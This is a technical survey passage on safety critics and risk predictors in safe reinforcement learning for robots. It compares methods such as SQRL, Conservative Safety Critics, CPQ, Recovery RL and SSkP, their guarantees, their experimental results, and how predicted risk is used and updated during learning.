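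Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) point out in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an online agent can correct such guesses by trying the actions, whereas an offline learner can't. When the guess is about risk, though, trying the action may cause an accident. Choosing actions by their estimated risk also makes the problem worse, because an agent that takes the lowest-risk estimate among many unfamiliar actions will tend to pick one whose risk the network underestimates.

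### How SQRL trains its critic

Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), a method from Srinivasan and colleagues, first pre-trains an agent in a setting where failures are tolerable, then fine-tunes it on the target task. The agent needs to see many unsafe states during pre-training, so SQRL uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards a policy for varying its actions as well as for doing the task.

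Varied experience is a problem because it includes data from reckless early policies. For example, an untrained robot might run along the dry ledge and slip with probability 0.10 at every step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a careful first step has a discounted risk of 0.44 if the robot then runs forever, compared with 0.018 if it then steps off. A critic trained on all of the agent's experience would mix such cases and reject careful steps.

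SQRL therefore keeps a large store of all experience to train the policy and a smaller one to train the critic. The smaller store holds recent episodes in which the agent drew actions from its current policy and discarded those whose risk, as estimated by the critic, was above the threshold. Safe actions in these episodes are mostly followed by safe behaviour, so the critic's targets are less pessimistic.

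A critic trained only on clearly safe actions would learn little about where actions become dangerous. During pre-training, SQRL therefore selects actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. If the critic has misjudged a dangerous action as safe, the agent soon discovers the error, while failures still do little harm.

The implementation departs from this design by taking the next action $a'$ in the Bellman target from the unconstrained policy, even though the episodes come from the constrained one. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that the critic is so pessimistic early in training that it would reject most safe actions. But the recursion estimates the risk of whichever policy supplies $a'$, so the critic is partly measuring the risk of actions that it will later prevent. This error at least makes the critic overestimate risk rather than underestimate it, and it should shrink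 in fine-tuning, where the policy's objective penalises actions with high estimated risk.

SQRL's critic gives little weight to failures more than a few steps away. By default, its discount factor is 0.7 and its risk threshold is 0.1. An action that makes a fall certain seven steps later has a discounted risk of $0.7^7 = 0.08$, so the agent may take it. The estimate rises above the threshold six steps before the fall, when no action can prevent it. An accurate ten-step classifier would have given the original action a risk of 1. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both settings for the best pre-training performance because tuning them on the target task would have been unsafe.

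### The transfer tests

All three tests were simulations in which the target task was a modified or harder version of the pre-training task. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the competing methods the same pre-training and fine-tuning procedure.

In the two-dimensional navigation task with lava pits, every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with falls in about 1% of cases. A small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. During fine-tuning, it fell around 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC, which had no safety critic. A variant kept the speed the same and increased the friction under the robot's feet by 25%.

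In the last test, a simulated hand with five fingers had to turn a cube without dropping it. Pre-training covered quarter turns in four directions, and the target task added an eighth of a turn to each. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but SAC without a safety critic did the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the constrained policy as overly cautious. The safety critic probably rated many of the actions needed for the longer turn as too risky when they were harmless.

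These results are encouraging for mild changes. Pre-training lasted 500,000 steps for the walking robot and a million for the hand, and the reported rates exclude failures during that phase. The extra friction also gives the robot more grip, so the results don't show how it would handle the wet ledge.

### What the guarantee assumes

SQRL also comes with a theorem. Every policy that the agent tries during fine-tuning has a discounted failure probability no higher than the threshold $\varepsilon$, provided that four assumptions hold:

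1. The critic's estimate is exactly right for every state and action in its experience.
2. Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with probability greater than $\varepsilon$.
3. The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that the agent meets during fine-tuning.
4. In every safe state, some action has a chance of leading to another safe state.

Srinivasan and colleagues state plainly that they make these assumptions for the analysis and not in the experiments.

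The second assumption is important because it lets an accurate critic block every action that might fail at the next step, so small risks never build up. Strictly, the probability of failure has to exceed $\varepsilon/\gamma$, which is 0.14 at the default settings, because the discount lowers the estimate. The ledge violates the assumption because a slip has a probability of only 0.02. A robot that keeps walking along it has a discounted risk of 0.04 at every step, well below 0.1, but it falls within a hundred steps 87% of the time.

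The fourth assumption is too weak as written. An action that is safe one time in a thousand satisfies it, but the agent needs an action whose estimated risk is below the threshold. The proof in the appendix adds this condition at the end.

Coverage is the hardest to satisfy, because the point of fine-tuning is to learn something new. A robot that walks faster reaches joint angles and speeds that it never reached in pre-training, and the first assumption doesn't guarantee the critic's accuracy there. Covering the states and actions is also not enough if the dynamics change, as when rain wets the ledge. Srinivasan and colleagues list the critic's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as further work.

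### Raising the estimate for unfamiliar actions

If a network has to guess, one can at least push the guesses upwards. Bharadhwaj and colleagues do this with Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), which adds a term to the loss:

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{(Bellman error)}^2$$

$D$ is the stored experience and $\pi$ the current policy. Minimising the first part raises the estimates for actions the policy would now take in the recorded states, and minimising the second lowers them for actions in the data. The two effects cancel where the policy behaves like the data. Kumar and colleagues devised the technique with the signs reversed, to keep offline learners from overestimating rewards.

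For a simple table of values, setting the derivative to zero shows how large the adjustment is. If the data contain an action with frequency $\beta$ and the policy takes it with probability $\pi$, one update gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the data for a state contain 90% careful steps and 10% long strides, while the current policy chooses each half the time. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimated risk of a long stride rises by 0.20, say from 0.15 to 0.35, and that of a careful step falls by 0.02. The adjustment is never negative when averaged over the policy's choices, so the critic overestimates risk on the whole. But it can underestimate the risk of a single action that is common in the data and rare in the policy, which matters because the agent compares each action's estimated risk with the threshold.

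Bharadhwaj and colleagues use this overestimate to bound the failure probability of each new policy. With their published settings, a discount of 0.99 and a limit of 0.01 on how far the policy may move in one update, the bound works out at about

$$\chi + 1{,}400\,\epsilon_C - 100\,\Delta,$$

plus an allowance for sampling error, and it holds with high probability. Here $\chi$ is the failure probability that the developer permits, $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in risk that the new policy's choices make in any state, and $\Delta$ is the average overestimate. The bound is therefore close to useless unless the critic overestimates by some 14 times $\epsilon_C$. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with making $\Delta$ that large: no action would pass the threshold and the agent would stop. In practice they let the agent act anyway after 100 attempts to find a safe action,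 and accept that the guarantee fails early in training.

The experiments are stronger evidence for CSC than the bound is. On five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs, CSC failed up to 50% less often than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar task performance. Failures still occurred when the permitted failure probability was 0, mostly early in training while the critic was inaccurate. The average failure rate dropped below the specified limit after about 500 episodes.

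Those agents started without recorded data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also gave each method 1,000 examples from a car navigation task, labeled by whether the car was inside a trap. Every method then had fewer failures, and CSC improved the most. They attribute its larger improvement to conservative training. The closest comparison, which used a safety critic made of 20 networks without the conservative term, supports this explanation, but the test covered one task with four runs per method.

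### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), developed by Xu and colleagues, is for agents that learn entirely from recordings. It marks unfamiliar actions as violations and lets the policy choose freely among familiar ones, without having to stay close to the recorded behaviour. If half of the recordings are unsafe, a policy that resembles them will be unsafe too, even if a safety critic is also trained. Deleting the unsafe half would lose the most rewarding examples.

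To tell familiar actions from unfamiliar ones, Xu and colleagues first train a network that compresses recorded actions into codes and reconstructs them. Familiar actions get codes close to a standard bell curve. If the policy proposes an action whose code is too far from it, an extra term in the critic's loss raises that action's estimated cost above the safety limit $l$, with a target of 1.5 times $l$. The estimates for familiar actions should stay about where the Bellman recursion puts them, whereas CSC lowers some of them.

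Xu and colleagues call the resulting critic "distorted". Subtracting its output from the reward as a penalty did not work well, so they use it only as a yes-or-no test. When the agent learns the value of an action, any next action with an estimated cost above $l$ is given a value of zero. The critic can therefore no longer distinguish a known danger from an untried action.

On three simulated robots, CPQ earned more reward than the alternatives while staying within the cost limit. Its total cost was sometimes well below the limit because the familiarity test had wrongly flagged recorded actions. However, these tests are weak evidence that CPQ can predict accidents. The cost was the torque the agent applied to its joints, which is a direct function of the action and present at every step, whereas a fall is rare and depends on what happens after the action. Each robot also had two million recorded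 samples, half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one, which cover far more than a few careful demonstrations would.

CPQ also doesn't address unfamiliar *states*, because it trains only on states from the recordings. Its main theorem assumes that each flagged action has a non-zero probability in the data, so the proof doesn't cover actions that never occur there. If a robot drifts somewhere new, the critic could rate everything there as safe.

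In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, Boetius and Leue (2024) propose correcting known mistakes instead. Their critic estimates the smallest safety margin along the agent's future path, which is negative if the path ever becomes unsafe. Whenever a search finds a starting state from which the agent fails, they retrain the critic, constraining its output there to be negative. They warn that the critic may forget old failures as the policy changes, unless the old trajectories stay in the constraint. They have not yet tested the algorithm.

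### Fixing what the agent does next

The policy dependence disappears if the critic rates a whole manoeuvre that runs the same way every time. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, do this with *options*, ready-made behaviours such as "drive to the next junction on the left". If $\beta$ is the chance that option $o$ ends on reaching $s'$, the probability of completing it safely is

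$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big(\beta + (1-\beta)\,P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big)\Big].$$

This recursion needs no discount, because every option ends within a limited number of steps. For the option "walk ten steps along the dry ledge", it gives a risk of 0.18, whatever the agent does afterwards. Developers can train the critic on steps collected under any high-level policy, so it is well suited to recorded data.

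In a simulated city grid with pedestrians and a forbidden zone, an agent with a pre-trained critic of this kind had almost no violations. When the critic learned alongside the agent, total violations on the larger map were 87% lower than for an agent that chose among the same options without a critic, and 83% lower than for one trained with a penalty on violations. But the grid is an easy case, because the agent observes only its position and whether it is school time, hand-written rules correctly label the safety of each step, and the options are given in advance. An option can also end safely in a place where every next option is dangerous, and the safety estimate for the first option doesn't include that danger.

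### Critic or classifier

A critic can use data that a classifier can't. When a recording stops too early for a ten-step label, the critic uses its estimate for the last recorded state. It can also combine recordings. If one demonstrator stumbles at a certain point and recovers, and another stumbles at the same point and falls, the critic learns that the point is dangerous and raises its risk estimate for the steps that led there in both recordings. A classifier labels the earlier steps of the first recording as uneventful. However, if every recording shows an expert recovering, the critic, like a classifier, will learn that stumbling is harmless.

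However, a critic's errors build up because its training targets contain its own estimates, whereas a classifier's labels come from observed outcomes. If the network adds a constant error of 0.01 to every update on the dry ledge, the final estimate is wrong by $0.01/(1-0.98\,\gamma)$, which is 0.08 at a discount of 0.9 and 0.34 at 0.99. Each update therefore has to be more accurate when the critic looks further ahead.

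Ju and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their network learns from $H$-step labels, with less weight on unsafe examples that are further from the violation, because those labels are less reliable. A second loss term compares safety values at successive steps and penalizes sharp drops on safe stretches and sharp rises on unsafe ones. This gives some of the consistency of a Bellman recursion while the labels still come from observed outcomes. They also train several networks and average the most pessimistic outputs, since a single network can be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions.

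Researchers on offline learning disagree about whether to keep a separate critic for safety costs. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that estimating a new policy's cost from old data is too unstable, and that errors can spread from one round of training to the next. They instead subtract a weighted cost from the reward and use a selection algorithm to find which of a few weights works. The agent then has no separate risk estimate to compare with a threshold. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep a cost critic and use it as a penalty while training a policy that imitates recorded sequences. Both groups report better results than earlier methods on tasks from the DSRL benchmark, so their scores don't show which approach is better.

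Most of these studies judge a critic by how the agent performs with it. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) instead directly compares a critic's predictions with what happened. The critic selects training situations for four-legged robots. Over six training runs, the rank correlation between predicted and realised discounted safety outcomes was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. That is good enough for deciding which situations to practise, but it is weaker support for setting a threshold on the predictions, because rank correlation measures only their order, not the accuracy of their values.

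## How predicted risk decides what the agent does

Suppose a robot on a ledge can take a careful step with a predicted risk of 0.05 or a long stride with a risk of 0.35, and the risk threshold is 0.2. A developer can use these estimates in four ways. The agent can discard the stride and choose again, hand control to a second policy, search for the action with the lowest risk, or learn over many episodes to stop proposing such strides. The consequences of false alarms and missed dangers differ among these four uses.

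### Masking actions above the threshold

In SQRL, a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, the agent samples several candidate actions from its policy. It discards those with an estimated risk above the threshold and picks one of the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. On the ledge, it would take the careful step even if the policy gave the stride a higher probability. If every candidate is above the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

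A false alarm does little harm if another useful action passes, but much more if the predictor wrongly rejects every useful action. In the SQRL experiments, the lowest-risk fallback actions usually steadied the robot but also limited the reward it could earn for the rest of the episode.

If the predictor misses a danger and assigns the stride a risk of 0.15, the mask has no effect on it. The agent then strides about as often as it would without a predictor, so the damage depends on the probability the policy assigns to striding.

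Ju and colleagues correct a risky action instead of discarding it. Their shield moves the proposed action $u_0$ in the direction $a$ that raises predicted safety fastest:

$$u^\star = u_0 + \frac{[\,c - a^\top u_0\,]_+}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\; a$$

The bracket is how far the action falls short of the safety requirement $c$, or zero if the action meets it. $\sigma$ is the disagreement among the networks that make the prediction, and $\lambda_s$ is a constant. More disagreement makes the correction smaller. This is strange for a safety device, since networks disagree most in unfamiliar situations. One defense is that networks that disagree are also a poor guide to which direction is safer. Averaging their outputs pessimistically also tends to increase the shortfall. In the one rollout that Ju and colleagues plot in detail, the corrections came mainly when disagreement was high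 and predicted safety was low.

They also found that false alarms can make a robot less safe. An unnecessary correction can spoil a step that would have kept the robot upright. Looking half a second ahead worked best for their four-legged robot. With a one-second horizon, the shield intervened more often, reward fell, and in some conditions the robot completed fewer episodes without falling.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

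A mask can only choose among actions that the task policy proposes. If that policy has learned to run and the robot is about to fall, every candidate may be a running step. Recovery RL, the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, trains a second policy for these moments. The *task policy* learns only to earn reward, and the *recovery policy* learns only to lower the safety critic's estimate. At every step:

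1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates its risk.
3. If the estimate is at or below the threshold, the agent takes the action.
4. Otherwise the recovery policy supplies a different action, and the agent takes that one without checking it.

The critic and the recovery policy first train on demonstrations of violations, with 6,000 to 20,000 recorded steps per task. Violations made up 1.8% of the steps in the block-lifting task and 17% in a maze that the agent sees through a camera.

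The handover can keep the task policy from learning that its proposal was a poor one. Suppose it proposes a stride and the recovery policy steps back instead. If the record says "stepped back, earned little", the task policy learns nothing about striding and will propose the stride again. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore *relabel* the record before training the task policy on it, replacing the executed action with the proposed one. The task policy then trains on "proposed a stride, ended up further back, earned little" and learns to propose something else. The critic and the recovery policy still train on the executed action. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block-lifting task.

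In effect, the task policy learns in a modified world where actions the critic judges dangerous turn into retreats. False alarms can therefore do lasting harm. If the critic wrongly rejects a harmless stride, the agent loses progress at that moment, and the relabelled record also trains the task policy as if strides made no progress. The record stays in memory after the critic has been corrected, so the task policy may keep avoiding the stride for some time.

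If the predictor misses a danger, the recovery policy gets control too late to help, or not at all. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes this problem in filters that judge safety with a learned model of the world. If the model predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, the filter intervenes late, just when the robot most needs it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that such filters can confidently rate unfamiliar, risky situations as safe.

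### How well Recovery RL worked

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the methods on six simulated tasks, with ten runs of each method from different random seeds. Three were two-dimensional navigation tasks, one was the camera maze, and two were versions of the block-lifting task, one of which had another arm moving through the workspace. They also tested the methods on a physical surgical robot, with three runs per method. Guided by camera images, the robot had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles.

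Each method's score was its total successes divided by its total violations, with 1 added to both numbers to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the robot. The robot experiments compared it with fewer methods, only an unconstrained agent and one trained with a Lagrangian penalty.

In the simulated comparison, four of the competing methods, including SQRL, used the same safety critic as Recovery RL, pretrained in the same way, so differences between them and Recovery RL come from how the agent used the critic's estimates. But Thananjeyan and colleagues first tuned the critic's discount and the risk threshold for Recovery RL, then used the same values for the others. Values that suit handing control to a recovery policy may not suit masking risky actions, so some of Recovery RL's advantage could be due to tuning.

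Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free policy is a network trained to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. The model-based policy uses a learned model to predict where sequences of actions would lead, then chooses the sequence with the lowest total estimated risk. Both beat earlier methods at navigation, but only the model-based policy clearly did so in the block-lifting tasks. They suggest that it compensates better for errors in the critic. This is plausible, because one estimate that is much too low has less effect on a sum than on a policy trained directly towards it. They didn't test the explanation, for instance by deliberately adding errors to the critic.

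They recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The table leaves out the two simplest navigation tasks, which had almost no violations.

| Task | Model-free recovery in control | Model-based recovery in control |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen by camera | 72% | 58% |
| Block lifting | 95% | 98% |
| Block lifting, moving arm | 55% | 27% |
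| Surgical robot | 0% | not run |

In ordinary block lifting, nearly all violations occurred because the recovery policy failed to prevent them after the critic had detected the danger. In the physical test on the surgical robot, every violation occurred because the critic failed to detect the danger.

Even the high percentages don't show that the critic warned in time, because a late warning also counts as a failure of the recovery policy. As in SQRL, the tuned settings made late warnings likely. In the maze, the discount was 0.5 and the threshold 0.15. A certain collision three steps away has a discounted risk of $0.5^3 = 0.125$, which is below the threshold, so even a perfect critic would hand over only two steps before the collision. The same calculation gives between three and eight steps for the other tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues propose that the alarm could call a human supervisor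 where recovery is hard to learn, but that would need either slow steps or a much earlier alarm.

### Searching for the lowest-risk option

SSkP has no threshold. Zhang and Guo have the agent search for a skill, a sequence of ten actions, with the lowest predicted risk. They use the cross-entropy method, a general search procedure that repeatedly samples options and concentrates on the best ones:

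1. The current policy proposes 512 skills, and the planner fits a bell curve to each of the ten numbers that describe a skill.
2. The planner draws 512 new skills from these curves and predicts the risk of each.
3. It keeps the 64 with the lowest predictions and refits the curves to them.
4. After six rounds of steps 2 and 3, it draws one skill from the final curves, and the agent executes it.

This search doesn't use reward, which affects the choice only through the policy that supplies the starting point. If the policy proposes strides with a risk of 0.02 and shuffling has a risk of 0.01, the planner moves towards shuffling, whereas a mask with a threshold of 0.2 would allow the strides.

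*LS3* (2021), a method for robots that learn from camera images, searches for high-reward action sequences and gives a large negative reward to any that violate a safety constraint. One constraint uses a learned set of safe states, with an initial threshold of 0.8. If no plan satisfies it, the planner multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and starts again, lowering it to 0.64, then to about 0.51. This ensures the robot always has an action to take, but it weakens the safety requirement most in situations where the planner has the most trouble meeting it.

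The conservative safety critics of Bharadhwaj and colleagues also act mostly as a search, although they look like a mask. The agent draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, whether or not any passed the threshold. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)$ times the permitted failure rate minus the failure rate in the last round of training, or $(1-\gamma)(\text{permitted} - \text{observed})$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a permitted rate of 0.1 and an observed rate of 0.04, it is 0.0006. If the observed rate exceeds the permitted rate, the threshold is negative and no true probability can pass it.

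In a search, a false alarm makes the planner reject a harmless skill. The agent still acts, but it may earn less reward. A missed danger is worse in a search than under a mask, because the planner favours skills whose risk the predictor underestimates.

### Why search finds the predictor's mistakes

Suppose all 512 skills have a true risk of 0.2, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the 512 predictions will be around 0.05. The search appears to have cut the risk by three-quarters, but it has only found the largest underestimate, and the true risk is still 0.2. Drawing actions until one passes a mask has the same weakness. Only 2.3% of these skills would pass a threshold of 0.1 by mistake, but an agent that tries up to 100 of them would find one that passes 90% of the time.

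Search does help when options really differ in risk and the errors are small by comparison. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) sets this out for robots that plan from images, writing the planner's cost as

$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the prediction error. Choosing the lowest $c$ favours a low real cost and a large negative error alike. When there is little left to gain in real cost, a larger search mostly lowers the predicted cost. The analysis assumes a fixed set of options whose errors are independent of their real costs. The cross-entropy method doesn't keep the set fixed. It moves towards regions with low predictions, and since a neural network's errors tend to be similar for similar inputs, it can settle in a whole region of underestimates.

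Zhang and Guo plot predicted risk over the six planning rounds. The average prediction decreases for all sampled skills, for the best 64 and for the single best. It reaches a low level within four rounds in the Ant and Cheetah simulations, takes longer in Hopper, and also drops substantially in Humanoid. They conclude that the planner finds progressively safer skills, but the planner minimises predicted risk, so the curves would go down even if the predictor were useless. The curves are evidence that the search algorithm works, but they don't measure actual risk. One could measure actual risk by executing skills from each round in the simulator and counting how often the agent falls.

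*CriticJEPA* (2026) compares real and predicted cost for a planner that minimises its predicted distance from a goal. Across 720 planning situations and up to 90 rounds of search, the predicted distance kept falling, but the amount by which real cost exceeded predicted cost nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) separates the effect of search from the effect of the scores it uses. When planners scored plans with reward estimates learned from preferences, searching harder lowered the true return on every task but one. With perfect scores, searching harder preserved or improved the return on every task except Hopper, so errors in the learned scores usually caused the drop. Most variations on a good plan are worse than the plan itself, so the learned scores must be accurate enough to recover that loss before search gains anything. On the task where search helped,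 variations did little damage and the scores recovered most of it.

A stronger search algorithm doesn't always exploit errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared a gradient-based planner with ones that sample plans at random. All of them overestimated their returns by similar amounts, between 2.05 and 2.19 for ten-step plans and between 2.41 and 2.56 for thirty-step plans. These three experiments all concern rewards or distances to a goal, so the size of the effect for accident risk is unknown. The mechanism should still apply, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that a plan whose predicted safety cost is within a limit may exceed that limit in reality.

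Zhang and Guo provide better evidence for SSkP in two tests on Ant and Hopper that removed parts of the method. One version drew 512 skills from the policy and took the one with the lowest predicted risk, with no further rounds. It earned less reward than the full planner for a given number of violations. The version with no risk predictor did even worse, so the predictor's ranking must contain some information about danger.

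Six rounds of search beat one, even though more search might be expected to exploit prediction errors more. This is possibly because the one-round version always takes the single most extreme prediction, which is the one most likely to be a mistake. The full planner refits its curves to 64 skills each round, so an isolated underestimate has little influence, but a broad region of underestimates would still skew its choice.

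### Adding risk to the training objective

The fourth use changes what the policy learns. The simplest version subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a violation happens. This needs no predictor, but the agent has to commit violations to learn from the penalty. With a safety critic, the developer can instead subtract $\lambda\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$ at every step, which penalizes risky actions even when no violation follows.

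The developer still has to choose $\lambda$. A Lagrangian method adjusts it during training by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a) - \lambda\,(Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) - \varepsilon)\big],$$

where $R$ stands for the task reward and $\varepsilon$ is the threshold. After each policy update, $\lambda$ rises if the average predicted risk is above $\varepsilon$ and falls if it is below.

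This limits the average risk, which is much weaker than limiting the risk of each action. If the robot on the ledge takes the long stride with probability $p$, its average risk is $0.05 + 0.30\,p$. A threshold of 0.2 therefore lets it take the long stride up to half the time, while a mask with the same threshold would never allow it.

Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the Lagrangian method they compared against, which adjusts $\lambda$ automatically, still depended strongly on its starting value. The best starting value ranged from 10 to 5,000 across their tasks, and the best value for the simple violation penalty ranged from 20 to 3,000. An agent that has to learn safely in a new environment can't try out penalties across these ranges first.

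When the critic underestimates an action's risk, training pushes the policy towards that action if it brings high reward. Training is therefore another form of search, and it can exploit the critic's errors in the same way. Even when the critic's estimate is correct, the policy may take a dangerous action until it has learned to avoid it. If the critic overestimates the risk of a useful action, the policy learns to avoid that action and needs further training to unlearn this after the critic improves. With a mask, the action becomes available again as soon as its estimated risk drops.

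SQRL and conservative safety critics therefore combine a Lagrangian term with a check on each action. The check handles immediate danger, while the term trains the policy to propose fewer actions that the check would reject. Ju and colleagues similarly use an "anticipation loss" that penalises the squared distance between the policy's proposed action and the shield's corrected one. This trains the policy to need fewer corrections, but it also learns from corrections that were not justified.

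### What the success ratios hide

Zhang and Guo compared SSkP with three other methods on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. It counted as a violation when Ant or Hopper fell, or when the head of Cheetah or Humanoid hit the ground. They ran each method five times, for one million steps per run. The score is again reward per time step divided by violations, multiplied by 1,000.

| Robot | SSkP | SMBPO | Recovery RL | CPQ |
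|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 28.68 ± 16.74 | 13.12 ± 13.20 | 11.80 ± 2.17 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 ± 28.66 | 147.00 ± 37.63 | 146.30 ± 21.98 | 92.25 ± 44.68 |
| Hopper | 8.86 ± 1.93 | 5.74 ± 1.15 | 7.10 ± 1.91 | 6.21 ± 0.71 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 ± 0.34 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |

SSkP has the highest average on three robots and the second highest on Ant. The Humanoid result is a tie. On Cheetah and Hopper, SSkP leads the runner-up by only about 1.3 and 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance with five runs. The data may also have put Recovery RL at a disadvantage, because it was designed to learn from demonstrations full of violations and here received recordings of a well-trained agent that rarely committed any.

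The score doesn't show which methods had the fewest safety violations. CPQ had the fewest, but it learned so little that it has the lowest score on three of the four robots. On Ant, SMBPO had the highest score, although Zhang and Guo judge that it failed to learn a good policy. Separate plots of reward and violations show that, leaving CPQ aside, SSkP had about as many violations as the next best method on Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid. Its advantage on Hopper and Humanoid therefore comes mostly from higher reward.

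Recovery RL's ratio has a different weakness. When violations are rare, a few lucky runs can make one method look many times better than another. Suppose two agents each succeed 500 times, one with no violations and the other with 19. Their ratios are 501 and 25, a factor of 20. With 19 and 399 violations, the ratios would also differ by a factor of 20, although the gap would be 380 violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues also tuned every method to maximise this ratio, which may favour settings that produce more successes at the expense of more violations. Their separate counts of successes and violations ease this concern. In ordinary block lifting, Recovery RL with model-based recovery had both the most successes and the fewest violations. With the moving arm, it was safer than the next best method but succeeded less often.

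## Updating the predictor while the agent learns

Developers first train the risk predictor on recorded demonstrations. Once the agent starts acting, each step gives new evidence about which actions are dangerous, which developers can use to retrain the predictor. How well this works depends on how they mix new experience with old and on which actions the predictor lets the agent try.

### Three update loops

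SSkP, Recovery RL and SQRL retrain their predictors in different ways:

| | SSkP | Recovery RL | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data | one state-skill pair per step | every executed step | recent episodes with critic-checked actions |
| Older data | stay in the positive and unlabelled pools | stay in the same memory | make way for newer episodes |
| Training | after every episode | after every step | after each round of new episodes |

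Because a violation ends the episode, the predictor cannot learn from an accident before the next episode begins, whether it trains after every step or after every episode. Thananjeyan and colleagues take one training step per robot step, on 1,000 transitions drawn from memory. With 20,000 transitions in memory, a new accident has a one-in-twenty chance of being in the next batch. If a robot slips and falls on one wet step in ten, it has about a two-in-three chance of falling again before the first fall appears in any batch.

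The labels can also change between pre-training and deployment. In SSkP's demonstrations, every pair in the ten steps before a violation counts as positive. Online, Zhang and Guo label one skill at a time. If the robot falls during the third action of a skill, the three pairs from that skill go into the positive pool. The seven before them go into the unlabelled pool because they belong to the previous skill, which ended without a fall. If falls are equally likely at each of a skill's ten actions, an accident yields 5.5 positives on average instead of ten. The pair just before the fall is always labelled positive, but the pair ten steps before it is labelled positive only one time in ten. As online data accumulate, the predictor should therefore give less advance warning.

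On a physical robot, even the violation labels may be wrong. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise collisions from their surgical robot's joint readings. Any collision the network misses is labelled a safe step in the critic's training data.

### How fast new experience outweighs old

Recovery RL samples each training batch uniformly from the recorded and new transitions combined. With 20,000 recorded transitions, new ones make up a fifth of a batch after 5,000 steps and half only after 20,000. Averaged over the first 5,000 steps, new transitions are 11% of the data the critic trains on.

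This is slow if the environment has changed, and a larger set of demonstrations makes it slower. Suppose all 20,000 recorded steps come from the dry ledge, rain has since made it wet, and the critic has no input for wetness. At best, the critic learns the average slip probability over old and new steps. With a discount of 0.9, its estimate for walking on starts at 0.15 and passes a threshold of 0.2 when that average reaches 0.028. This takes about 2,150 steps on the wet ledge, including 215 falls. With only 1,000 recorded steps, it would take 108 steps, including 11 falls.

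The falls are much stronger evidence than this suggests. After about four falls, someone who knew the ledge was either dry or wet, and thought both equally likely, would be 95% sure it was wet. Developers train meta-learned predictors in advance on many environments to help them adapt at closer to this speed.

Keeping only recent experience, as SQRL does, corrects the estimate faster but makes it noisy. On the dry ledge, the last 50 steps contain two or more falls about a quarter of the time. If the critic learned only from those steps, two falls would be enough to push its estimate above 0.2.

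Developers can also set the shares of recorded and new data directly. In *Guardian*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train an Atari-playing agent on a mixture of recorded and new play. Most of each batch comes from recordings at first, and the share of new play rises along an S-shaped curve to one half. They report that this schedule, together with a gradual move from short to long stretches of play, made learning faster and more stable.

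Their mixture trains estimates of reward, not risk. If recordings permanently made up half of a risk predictor's training data, they would preserve what it learned from old accidents, but also its old errors. Suppose the recordings came from a wet ledge that is now dry. The average slip probability would stay at 0.06 and the estimated risk of walking on would stay at 0.35. The true risk is 0.15, and more practice would not correct the estimate.

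### Accidents that drop out of memory

New experience can also crowd out the most important examples, the demonstrated violations. The recordings for Recovery RL's block-lifting task contain 363 violations in 20,000 steps, so a batch of 1,000 has about 18. After 80,000 more steps without a violation, a batch would have fewer than four. The memory for this task would also be full, since it holds 100,000 transitions. If it discards the oldest first, as such memories usually do, it would then start deleting the demonstrations, including their violations.

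The agent could then repeatedly avoid a danger, forget it and return to it, as Lipton and colleagues described. Their separate store of dangerous examples prevents this, but it distorts how often violations appear in the training data unless the developer corrects for it. If violations make up 1.8% of experience and half of each batch, the developer needs to weight each violation by 0.036 and each uneventful example by 1.96.

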